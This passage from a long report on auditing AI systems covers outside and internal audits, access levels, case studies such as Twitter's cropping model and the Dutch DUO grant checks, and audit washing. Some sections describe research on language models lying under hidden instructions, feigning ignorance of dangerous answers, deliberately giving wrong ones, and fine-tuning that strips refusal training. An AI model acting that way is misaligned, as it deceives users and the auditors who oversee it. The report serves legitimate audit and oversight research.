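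Companies have reason to be wary of efficient auditing. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, point out that many methods reconstruct the model, which also lets the auditor copy it. They propose learning only how the model's answers compare across groups, and argue that reconstructing the model from those comparisons is computationally hard.

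### Legal and practical barriers

Outside auditors can get useful results without permission, but they may face legal trouble. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues wrote that scraping would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against unauthorised access to computers. Sandvig and other researchers later challenged the law in court, and in 2020 a federal judge held that creating fake job-seeker accounts in breach of a website's terms of service would not be a crime under it. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in a separate case the following year.

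Companies have other ways to stop an audit. Consumer Reports (2022) lists contract and copyright law among the remaining risks, and argues that fear of a lawsuit deters researchers. A platform can also close researchers' accounts, as Facebook did in 2021 to a New York University team collecting adverts donated by volunteers. The EU's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a right to public data from the largest online platforms, but not from the developer of a hiring tool. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

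Even an auditor with no legal worries would find the hospital's tool awkward to test. The pipeline drops anyone without a nursing licence, so the auditor would have to invent applicants with false licence numbers, and their applications would waste recruiters' time. The auditor could instead buy access to the developer's model and test it directly, but this would not test the hospital's filters and cut-off. Commercial services also limit how many queries a customer can send per minute and charge for them, so repeating an audit after each update is expensive. A company that recognises the auditor's queries might also answer them differently.

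On personalised platforms, two identical accounts may see different content because the platform is running an experiment or because one loaded the page a second later. Auditors can estimate this noise by running identical accounts side by side. If the content differs as much between two accounts with female profiles as between a female and a male profile, the auditor has no evidence of discrimination.

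The hardest practical problem may be getting realistic inputs. Real job applications are confidential, and each employer holds only its own. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues divided a set of online comments among 20 simulated auditors, each of which estimated the same model's demographic parity gap. When the auditors' comments were similar, most estimates fell within a range 0.14 wide. When the comments differed greatly, the range grew to 1.81, out of a possible 2, and many auditors got the direction of the bias wrong.

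Pooling results can solve this if auditors add up their counts instead of averaging their gaps. Suppose two hospitals test the same tool on their own applicants.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Gap (men − women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 45 of 90 | 8 of 10 | −0.30 |
| Hospital B | 5 of 10 | 32 of 90 | 0.14 |
| Combined counts | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.10 |

The combined counts show that the tool selects men more often, although the average of the two hospitals' gaps, −0.08, suggests that it favours women. Each hospital needs to share only four numbers, so no applications leave either hospital.

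Without safeguards, pooling can fail if even a few auditors report dishonestly. In the same study, 2 dishonest auditors who joined 20 honest ones could invent enough results to make a clearly biased model look fair. Biswas and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting how many results each auditor can report at a time and giving less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. With this defence, no clearly biased model passed as fair, even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest, though audits of models close to the fairness limit were harder to protect. For the hiring tool, the obvious auditors are the hospitals that already hold real nurses' applications, but they are also the developer's customers and may not want to help prove that their own hiring was biased.

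## The case for examining systems from inside

A hospital that tests a hiring tool on real applications from nurses can measure how much the tool favours men, but it can't easily find out why. The developer's staff have the training records, the code and earlier versions of the model, so they can look for a cause, such as the software counting blank ratings as poor ones, before any nurse applies.

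Advocates of examining systems from inside want developers to audit their own systems before launch. They also want outside auditors to get some of the same access so that they can trace faults to their causes. Researchers did this with a US health-care algorithm, finding that it was biased because it used patients' costs as a stand-in for illness.

### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-known procedure for an internal audit. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed methods from aviation and medical devices, where manufacturers have to record how they designed a product and what they thought could go wrong. A dedicated team of employees carries out the audit in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting artefacts, testing and reflection.

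During scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm, with as little testing as possible. The product team gives them a description of the planned product and the company's stated ethical principles. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. For the hiring tool, they might interview nurses and recruiters as well as engineers about who could lose out, and learn that many nurses leave work for a year or two to raise children.

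Mapping is mostly about people. The auditors make a stakeholder map, a list of who worked on the system and what they did, and interview those people for what Raji and colleagues call an ethnographic field study. The interviews can reveal decisions that make sense separately but cause problems together. Managers at the hospitals don't rate nurses who are on leave, but an engineer at the developer assumed that managers left a rating blank when they had nothing good to say. Neither knows what the other did until an auditor talks to both. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which they list how each part of the system could fail and what would happen if it did.

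The artefacts in the third stage are documents produced during development. The auditors work from a design checklist of the documents that should exist, including a datasheet for the training data and a model card. If the datasheet doesn't mention missing ratings, the auditors can make the product team find out what happened to those ratings and write it down, while an outsider could only ask the team to do so.

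In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed. They could take 500 real CVs, add a year's career break to each and compare the scores before and after. Besides the test results, they produce an ethical risk analysis chart, which ranks each risk by likelihood and severity. A penalty for career breaks would rank well above an occasional error in reading CVs with two columns.

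Reflection means comparing the results with the principles from the first stage and deciding what to do. The auditors and engineers write a plan to reduce the risks. Here, they would remove the unrated nurses from the training data, retrain the model and repeat the tests. The auditors also compile a summary report and a design history file, from which somebody could later reconstruct the main decisions. The company may decide to abandon the product. Raji and colleagues work through two invented projects. A photo booth that detects smiles needs more varied training photos and a few design changes, but a tool to predict child abuse might have to be cancelled.

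The best argument for internal audits is probably that they can stop a launch, since outside testers seldom see a system before it is in use. But Raji and colleagues only propose this process, and didn't test whether it finds more faults than ordinary quality checks. They call the work "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which would be hard for companies that release new software every week. The process also has no pass mark, so the auditors still have to decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. Internal auditors also work for the company they are judging. Outsiders rarely see the results, which Verma and colleagues give as one reason the public doesn't find internal audits credible.

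### Twitter's image-cropping software

Twitter published an internal audit and then invited outsiders to improve on it. From 2018, the company used a model to crop users' photos so that previews would show the most interesting part. Twitter said it had tested the software for racial and gender bias before launch and found none. But in September 2020, users posted examples in which the preview showed a lighter-skinned person and cut out a darker-skinned one. One user ran 92 trials with a standard collection of portraits, but that was too few to settle whether the bias was systematic.

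*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a study by three Twitter researchers, confirmed that the platform's image cropping favoured some groups over others. Twitter reported that the crops departed from equal treatment by 8 per cent in favour of women over men, and by 4 per cent in favour of white over Black people.

With access to the model, the researchers could also look for causes. The model scores each point in a photo for how likely people are to look at it, and the software centres the crop on the highest-scoring point. This second step can greatly amplify a small difference. If one face has a top score of 0.51 and another 0.50, the preview may show only the first. If faces from one group always scored slightly higher, the software would choose them every time. Someone who saw only the finished crops would have found it hard to tell how much of the bias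 came from the model and how much from the cropping rule.

Yee and colleagues concluded that fairness metrics could not measure everything users complained about. Some crops showed a woman's body instead of her face, and users had no say in how Twitter cropped their pictures. Equal crop rates would not have solved either problem. The researchers recommended that Twitter drop this kind of cropping, and in 2021 it began showing most photos in full.

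That summer Twitter released the model and the cropping code and held a "bias bounty", a contest with prizes of up to $3,500 for finding harms that its staff had missed. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to see what raised the scores the model gave them. Making a face look younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned often raised the score. Other entrants found that the software tended to crop out older and disabled people and was more likely to keep Latin script than Arabic.

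This case gives only partial support to internal audits. Twitter's tests before launch missed the bias, and its users noticed it more than two years later. Full access was much more useful once people knew there was a bias to explain, and outsiders with the same model found harms that the staff had not. Twitter also had little to lose, because it could do without the feature. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it laid off most of the team that did this kind of work.

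### The Dutch student grant checks

An outside auditor can get much of an insider's access if the organisation cooperates. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays grants to students who live away from their parents. Some students claimed to have moved out when they hadn't, so from 2012 to 2023 DUO used an algorithm to help decide whom to check. It scored students from 0 to 180 using three inputs: type of education, age, and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents got higher scores, and a score of 60 or more counted as high risk. Staff then chose which students to investigate.

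In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers were defending against DUO had a migration background. This figure covered only students who had gone to a lawyer, and they may not have been typical of everyone DUO investigated. After the report, DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, to look for bias in the whole process.

DUO had no data on students' origins, because privacy law restricts collecting it. Earlier work had relied on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had records of where people and their parents were born. DUO sent it students' citizen numbers and risk categories, along with records of which students had been selected for a check, the outcomes and any appeals. The office matched this data to its own records and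 returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, with nothing on groups of fewer than ten. The auditors could therefore analyse data on more than 300,000 students without learning any individual's origin.

Because the auditors had data on students at each step, they could find out where the bias arose. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* reports that the risk score was biased against students with a non-European migration background, since more of them were in vocational education or lived near their parents. Staff then made the bias worse when they chose whom to investigate. Even among students with low risk scores, those of non-European descent got more visits from inspectors. The appeal procedure showed no bias. The agency had also found more improper grants in this group, but mainly because it had checked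 them more often, so the finding is a weak justification for the extra checks.

Nobody could have found all this by testing the algorithm alone. A reader of the three rules might have guessed that they would affect some groups more than others, but the rules don't show what the staff did afterwards.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used the same case to test whether an auditor could find the affected students without data on origin. The software starts with all students in one group. It repeatedly splits the group whose members' risk ratings vary most into two, putting students with similar education, age and distance together, until further splits would make the groups too small. It then checks the differences between the groups on a fifth of the students, who were set aside beforehand. For 2014, it divided 214,599 students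 into three groups.

| Typical members | Share of students | Rated high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, usually living far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students, usually living closer to their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

The last column comes from the statistics office, and the software didn't use it. The match between the last two columns is encouraging, but the test was easy because DUO's score depended only on education, age and distance. Sorting students by those three facts largely recovers DUO's own rules. The data on origin were needed to show that the rules put one ethnic group at a disadvantage. Holstege and colleagues recommend the method only as a starting point for human experts. They also couldn't compare error rates, because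 they knew the true outcome only for the 3,179 students DUO had reviewed by hand.

The audit had unusually large consequences. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. A Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory control process was invalid. In 2026 a state commission called for an end to this kind of profiling, as Cursor's *State Commission* reported. Still, DUO had used its three simple rules for more than ten years before anyone with access to the records checked them for bias. That check came only after the journalists had published their figure.

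### How much access outside auditors need

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Their main reason is that an auditor who can only submit inputs can find faults but can't show that there are none, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. The hiring tool might work well on thousands of test CVs and fail on a rare combination of details that nobody thought to test.

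White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. Suppose the tool has 300 numerical inputs, and an auditor wants to know which small change to an application would lower its score most. With black-box access, she would have to submit the application once as it is and once more for each input she changes, 301 queries in all. If she has the parameters, she can calculate the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the score responds to each input:

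gradient = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …, ∂f/∂x₃₀₀)

A single backward pass through a neural network gives all 300 numbers. The auditor can then move the application a small step in the worst direction and repeat the calculation.

She can also examine what the model represents internally, for example by training a simple classifier to guess an applicant's sex from the numbers in the model's hidden layers (those between the input and the output). If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is less likely to be treating men and women differently. This is stronger evidence than a few hundred equal scores, but it isn't conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed. A successful classifier wouldn't prove discrimination either, because a model can represent an applicant's sex without using it in the score.

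Casper and colleagues also want auditors to be able to fine-tune language models. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but other researchers have undone this training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can only chat with the model sees the refusals but can't tell how easily someone could remove them. This matters most when the developer plans to release the parameters or sell fine-tuning as a service.

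Outside-the-box access, to documents and training data, also lets auditors see which tests the developer has already run, so they can concentrate on the gaps. They can also trace a fault to its source. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked.

Cen and Alur put more weight on black-box access, which they consider the minimum for any audit. It provides evidence about the particular system being audited, whereas a document may describe that system wrongly. It also works for every kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Their view still leaves room for deeper access, because a minimum may not be enough, and they ask in which contexts auditors need more. Diakopoulos suggests matching access to the scope of the audit, and adds that an auditor may need it from several organisations. An auditor examining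 the hospital's hiring would need the model from the developer and the cut-off and filters from the hospital.

### Secrets and privacy

Developers fear that giving auditors deeper access will lead to leaks of their models. A rival could copy stolen parameters, and a criminal could remove the safeguards from a powerful model. While lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously and describe three kinds of safeguard against it.

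- The auditor can work remotely. She sends her analysis to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the results, so the parameters never leave the building. She could write and debug her code on a mock version first.
- She can work on site, in a secure room with full access. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.
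- The law can bind her as it binds financial auditors, with confidentiality agreements, rules on conflicts of interest and penalties for breaking them.

None of these is perfect. Some outputs, such as the results of multiplying parameters by the numbers they act on, could let an auditor reconstruct part of the model, so someone has to settle disputes about what the auditor may request. On-site work is expensive. A company can also attach conditions that limit what the auditor learns, as OpenAI did when the evaluator METR investigated its agents in August 2026. But a developer already trusts its secrets to hundreds of employees, some of whom will later work for competitors, and Casper and colleagues think employees may be a greater risk than auditors.

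The Dutch audit is a good precedent for handling the privacy problem, because a trusted third party matched the personal records and the auditors saw only totals. This works for counting students by origin, but it would be less useful to an auditor who needed to read individual CVs to see what the tool got wrong.

### Trading access for data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues asked how much each extra level of access helps an auditor, and whether more data or computing power could substitute for it. As auditors, they used small neural networks called probes, trained on examples with known answers. Across three tasks, they varied what access each probe had to the model, how many queries or replies it had, and its size, which stood for the auditor's computing power.

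| | Fairness gaps | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| What the probe decides | How far apart two groups' average predictions are | Whether the developer reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different input | Whether a reply is a lie |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
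| Probe's parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating fairness gaps. Goyal and colleagues measured the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true gap. Larger probes reduced this error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. For a tool with a true gap of 0.1, like the hospital's, an improvement of 0.10 could determine whether the estimate is useful.

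The result for access makes sense because a fairness gap is by definition a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The result for computing power may partly reflect the experiment's design. An ordinary auditor would subtract one average from the other, which takes almost no computing.

The second task imitates a developer who cheats. When the auditor submits an application, the developer secretly runs a different one and reports that result. To make the answer look plausible, the simulated developer chose a similar application that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the probe ranked altered answers above honest ones using the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

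Probes given only the final yes or no stayed at about 0.50, regardless of how much data and computing power they had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, for a total of roughly 0.69. This average includes probes with very little data. The gain from the layer nearest the input is plausible because that layer still carries detailed information about the application, which later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

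How much access the auditor needs also depends on how the developer cheats. In another version, the developer used the nearest input with the opposite decision. Such inputs tend to lie close to the model's cut-off, so probes detected the switch almost perfectly from the raw scores, without seeing any hidden layers.

To test lie detection, the researchers used about 5,000 replies from each of four language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen). In each case, a user had asked whether a simple statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the AUC for the largest probes, averaged over the four models.

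| What the probe could see | With 100 replies | With 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The same, with a summary of how probable the model found each word | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, with the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, with five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The first hidden layer made by far the biggest difference, and 100 replies with that layer gave slightly better results than 3,000 without it. A developer could therefore show an auditor one layer and withhold the rest without weakening the audit much. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUC by at most 0.035. With 3,000 replies and a smaller probe, the text alone gave an AUC of 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so a rule based on tests of Gemma would underestimate how much access an auditor of Mistral needs.

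These probes were much worse at recognising other kinds of lie. Those with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but 0.67 on others, such as a model's false claim not to know the answer to a dangerous question. When Llama and Mistral deliberately chose a wrong answer to such a question, the probes did no better than chance. Training on more replies often made this worse. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason.

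The experiments support the idea that regulators should set access, data and computing power together, according to the audit's purpose. They are weaker evidence for any particular amount of each. The small classifiers had five inputs and learned from artificial data, while a real hiring model may read a whole CV. For the first two tasks, the researchers trained the probes on more than 1,000 models whose right answers they knew, but a real auditor usually has only one model and doesn't know the answers. The fairness results are also the best of 64 runs at each setting, so an auditor with a single attempt couldn't rely on matching them. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might achieve more with the same resources.

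The experiments also leave out the uses of access for which Casper and colleagues make their strongest case. None of the probes required searching for a rare failure, fine-tuning a model or explaining why a gap existed, and no access level included the training data or the code.

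## The case against relying on audits

An audit of a hospital's hiring tool could achieve nothing even if the developer gave the auditor the model, the data and plenty of computing power. The developer may have picked an auditor it expected to be lenient and asked her to test only for differences between men and women. It may be free to ignore any problem she finds, and it can advertise the result if she finds none. Sceptics think such conditions are common and that better access alone would change little.

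### Who pays the auditor and sets the scope

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from ORCAA, a consultancy run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), ORCAA reviewed the documentation of just one HireVue assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. Birhane and colleagues add that HireVue did not announce it would stop analysing applicants' faces until a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

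An audit that the company pays for can still be informative. pymetrics, another company that screens job candidates, funded a study in which outside researchers examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. The researchers published their methods and results in full. But pymetrics helped to frame the questions, and several of its employees were co-authors. When it marketed the study as a "third-party audit", other researchers objected in an open letter, as Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) recount in *Who Audits the Auditors?*

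The best evidence that payment affects auditors' reports comes from outside AI. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial that Esther Duflo and others ran among factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally hired their own auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of them, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit. The trial made all three changes together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

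Other studies have found that car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and that monitors in nearly 17,000 supplier audits were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

AI companies have some choice over who audits them, when, and in how much depth. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes developers engaging outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves much to the developer's judgement. Companies can also switch auditors, as X has done under EU law. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Assessors' incentive to please clients may get stronger as the market grows. The UK Government's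 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance (checks that a system is trustworthy) in the UK, and valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024.

### What auditors leave out

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also provide the most detailed survey of auditors' working conditions. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing, interviewed ten leaders in the field and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and fewer answered some questions. Most respondents were in the US, and the survey predates compulsory audits of hiring tools in New York.

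About 77 per cent of the auditors said they assessed a system's accuracy and fairness, and the same share assessed the quality of its training data. Only 51 per cent checked whether people had a good way to report harm. Of 46 auditors, 19 said it was critical to involve the people most at risk, but only 2 provided documents showing that they had done so. Confidentiality agreements may have prevented others from sharing theirs.

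These figures show that auditors favour what they can count, but not that counting displaces everything else, since half of them looked at how people could report harm. Evidence of displacement would be audits in which easy measurements used up the time or money for more important questions.

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) focuses more on decisions a company makes before the audit begins. Its main example is the US health-care algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients with the same risk score were considerably sicker. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. If the developer had asked an auditor only how accurately the algorithm predicted costs, the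 auditor might have found nothing wrong.

But researchers discovered the problem by auditing the algorithm. They could compare its scores with patients' actual health, and they questioned whether cost was the right thing to predict. The example is therefore a better argument for widening the scope of audits than for giving up on them. Ragnedda and Ruiu themselves want auditors to also examine who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. For the hiring tool, this would mean asking why a good rating from a manager counts as proof of a good nurse, and whether a rejected nurse can reach someone with the power to reconsider.

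Widening an audit's scope has limits too. Birhane and colleagues think some harms are unsuitable for auditing, such as surveillance discouraging people from speaking freely, or the concentration of power in a few companies. An auditor could find that a facial recognition system is equally accurate for everyone without learning how it affects political protest.

### Audit washing

Sceptics worry that such a result can make a system look more acceptable than it is. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu popularised the term "audit washing" for this in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022). They argue that as long as "audit" has no settled meaning, and standards and independence are weak, a company can get credit for being audited without having shown much about its system.

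Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this claim did not address the legal challenges over how Clearview had obtained its photographs of people's faces. Even if the accuracy figure was correct, it could have distracted people from the main objection.

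Ragnedda and Ruiu call a related problem "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor confirms that the system meets the target. The auditor then appears to have approved the choice, although nobody asked her about it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. For example, a hospital could believe that an audit of selection rates had vindicated its decision to let software reject nurses.

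Legislators can't easily solve this by defining an audit. In the survey, 47 per cent of respondents wanted the law to specify what an audit involves, and 53 per cent preferred standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing company, feared that if the law required audits without defining them, disingenuous firms would rush to sell them. O'Neil, however, feared that a legal definition would be too narrow.

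Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, go further and argue that current approaches to auditing can be actively harmful. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly individual cases like Clearview's. Nobody seems to have measured how often an audit leads people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected.

### What happens after a bad result

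A critical audit may also have no consequences. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the auditors they surveyed had recommended changes that the company didn't make. That figure would include an auditor who saw a company reject only one recommendation out of fifty, so it is less alarming than it sounds. It is more worrying that 28 of 43 auditors said they lacked a commitment from companies to fix problems within a set time, and that 23 couldn't require changes before a system went into use.

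Some companies would rather not know what an audit would find. Several interviewees said that lawyers had discouraged audits because a company that finds discrimination in its own system may become liable for it. Findings are also easier to ignore when they are kept secret. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, 7 provided documentation and only 4 provided results, although 82 per cent of auditors agreed in principle that at least some of this material should be public.

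Birhane and colleagues looked for audits that had led to change. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed examples from six other groups, including journalists, law firms, regulators and consultancies. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, and only 14 per cent of the studies of products, models or algorithms mentioned accountability in their abstracts. Journalists had the most impact. One investigation led to the abolition of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients when allocating liver transplants. Civil society groups also had an impact, often by going to court. The ACLU won an injunction against an algorithm's welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The impact of the three consultancies in the review was mostly unclear.

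The ranking is less certain than the individual cases. Birhane and colleagues chose two of the most prominent news outlets to represent journalism, so they were likely to find successes. Journalists publish their results, while a consultancy's client may fix a fault without anyone outside hearing about it. Birhane and colleagues also conclude that an audit's effect depends less on who conducts it than on factors such as its goal, scope and communication. The more effective audits tended to name a company and make specific demands.

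### Proposals for better audits

Most of these critics want to reform audits rather than abolish them. In the survey, 95 per cent of respondents thought the law should require audits of at least some AI systems. Raji and colleagues studied 13 existing audit systems, in fields from nursing homes to organic food, and made proposals that address several of the sceptics' complaints.

One proposal for making auditors more independent would have a regulator or accreditation body choose them, or pay them from a central fund. An oversight board would set standards, discipline auditors who broke the rules and decide whether to ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Auditors would also need accreditation, which was compulsory in every system examined for the proposal where a company selects and pays its own third-party auditor.

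According to Raji and colleagues, earlier research strongly supports training, common standards and accreditation, which usually comes from a non-governmental body. The evidence for government licensing is more mixed; studies of changes in licensing rules for accountants, for example, found no meaningful effect on quality. Training seems to matter more. Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Despite the research supporting accreditation, the auditors and other experts in the AI survey ranked it among the least important of 13 possible legal measures.

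Raji and colleagues also want a legal route to protected access, so that auditors don't depend on a company's goodwill. They cite the US government's tests of facial recognition, in which companies give access to their systems through a custom interface that protects the model.

A national incident reporting system would help auditors decide what to examine. Complaints about nursing homes, for example, predicted how well the homes did in later inspections. If forty nurses reported rejections after a career break, an auditor would know to test the effect of career breaks. But people in poorer neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about problems such as bad roads, so a system that relies on complaints could miss the people whose reports are most needed. A register of audit results would make it harder for companies to hide bad ones.

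Auditors could still ask the wrong question. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York's hiring law, whose scope seems too narrow to change what employers do. An earlier report (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2025) sets out conditions for avoiding this. An assessment should be as independent and specific as its goal requires, and auditors should disclose their methods, assumptions and the version they tested. By this standard, a developer looking for bugs could use its own staff, but one that wants the public to believe its tool is fair would need an independent assessor.

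### The comparison with financial auditing

Financial auditing is the usual model for these reforms, and it developed partly in response to failures. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as for auditing its accounts. Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Auditors may not help to prepare the accounts they audit, and firms have to change the partner in charge periodically. Regulators can fine auditors or bar them from the industry.

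The board's inspections seem to have helped. Raji and colleagues cite studies finding that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it couldn't, and that inspections drove some low-quality auditors out of the market. The evidence on rotation is weaker, because a new auditor may be more independent but also knows less about the company. The law is also expensive. One study put the average cost of complying with its reporting rules at $2.2 million per public company.

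Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, and serious failures still happen. In 2024 US regulators permanently barred the accounting firm BF Borgers over deficient work that affected more than 1,500 company filings. By then, investors had relied on the firm's work for years.

AI auditors would be harder to oversee in the same way. An inspector can check a financial audit against detailed accounting and auditing standards, whereas only 7 per cent of the AI auditors in the survey used a standardised framework and set of tools. Without an agreed standard, a board would struggle to show that an auditor had done a bad job. Manheim and colleagues therefore want permanent boards to set the standards, and think industry-led standards lack credibility. They would also have auditors examine the whole development process instead of only the finished product.

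### What evidence would settle the dispute

Most of the sceptics' claims are empirical, and researchers could test them directly.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and selection by the company make auditors lenient | Auditors whom a regulator assigns at random find more faults in the same systems | Both groups find the same faults |
| Easy measurements displace important ones | Serious harms that people report later mostly fall outside what auditors examined | Auditors had usually examined those harms |
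| A pass gives a system undeserved legitimacy | Buyers or applicants who hear of a narrow audit also trust the system on matters that nobody tested | They trust it only on what the auditor tested |
| Companies ignore bad results | Faults remain a year later as often in audited systems as in similar unaudited ones | Companies fix faults more often after an audit |

Researchers could run the third test with a few hundred volunteers and two versions of a product description. The other tests need records of which systems auditors examined, what they found and what the company did next. As long as most of those records stay confidential, both sceptics and supporters have to argue from the cases that happen to become public.

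Whether a hospital should use software to reject nursing applicants at all is partly a question of values. Evidence about errors and costs matters, but people could agree on all of it and still disagree about whether a person should read every application.

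## Whether the auditor sees the system that users meet

An independent, well-trained auditor who is free to publish can still be wrong about the hiring tool if she tests a different system from the one that scores nurses. Suppose a regulator orders an audit and the developer sets up a special account for the auditor to submit applications. Her results apply to the hospital's hiring only if the account uses the same model, filters and cut-off as the hospital. The account might run an old version by mistake, or lack the hospital's filters. A dishonest developer could also give the auditor better answers than applicants get, which researchers call "fairwashing".

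### Research data and public services

Most of the largest online platforms run a research API, an interface for programs, to carry out their EU duty to share public data with researchers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, compared two of these APIs with what users saw. Their automated accounts recorded more than 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. The researchers could find only about 75 per cent of the TikTok posts and 50 per cent of the Instagram posts through the APIs.

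A large part of this gap has a known cause. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49 per cent of the Instagram posts came from smaller accounts. Meta has since lowered the minimum to 100 followers, which would exclude only about 2.5 per cent of those Instagram posts. TikTok leaves out users under 18, and neither interface returns deleted posts. The missing posts therefore aren't evidence of deceit, but they would still distort a study of elections, because political posts were less likely to stay online. By early March 2025, only 54 per cent of the political TikTok posts were still available, compared with 79 per cent of the others. The interfaces also omitted fields that seem to record whether a platform had flagged a post or limited its reach.

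Deletions explain only some of the gaps in the data TikTok gives researchers. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) describes a check of 70,239 posts from users' donated viewing histories. About 36 per cent were deleted or private, but 62.7 per cent were public on TikTok and still unavailable through the research interface. The European Commission has preliminarily found both TikTok and Meta in breach of their duty to give researchers access.

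Such differences can also damage finished research. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites two collaborations between Meta and academics. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in the data Meta supplied. In the other, critics found that Facebook's algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study.

### Why one source is not enough

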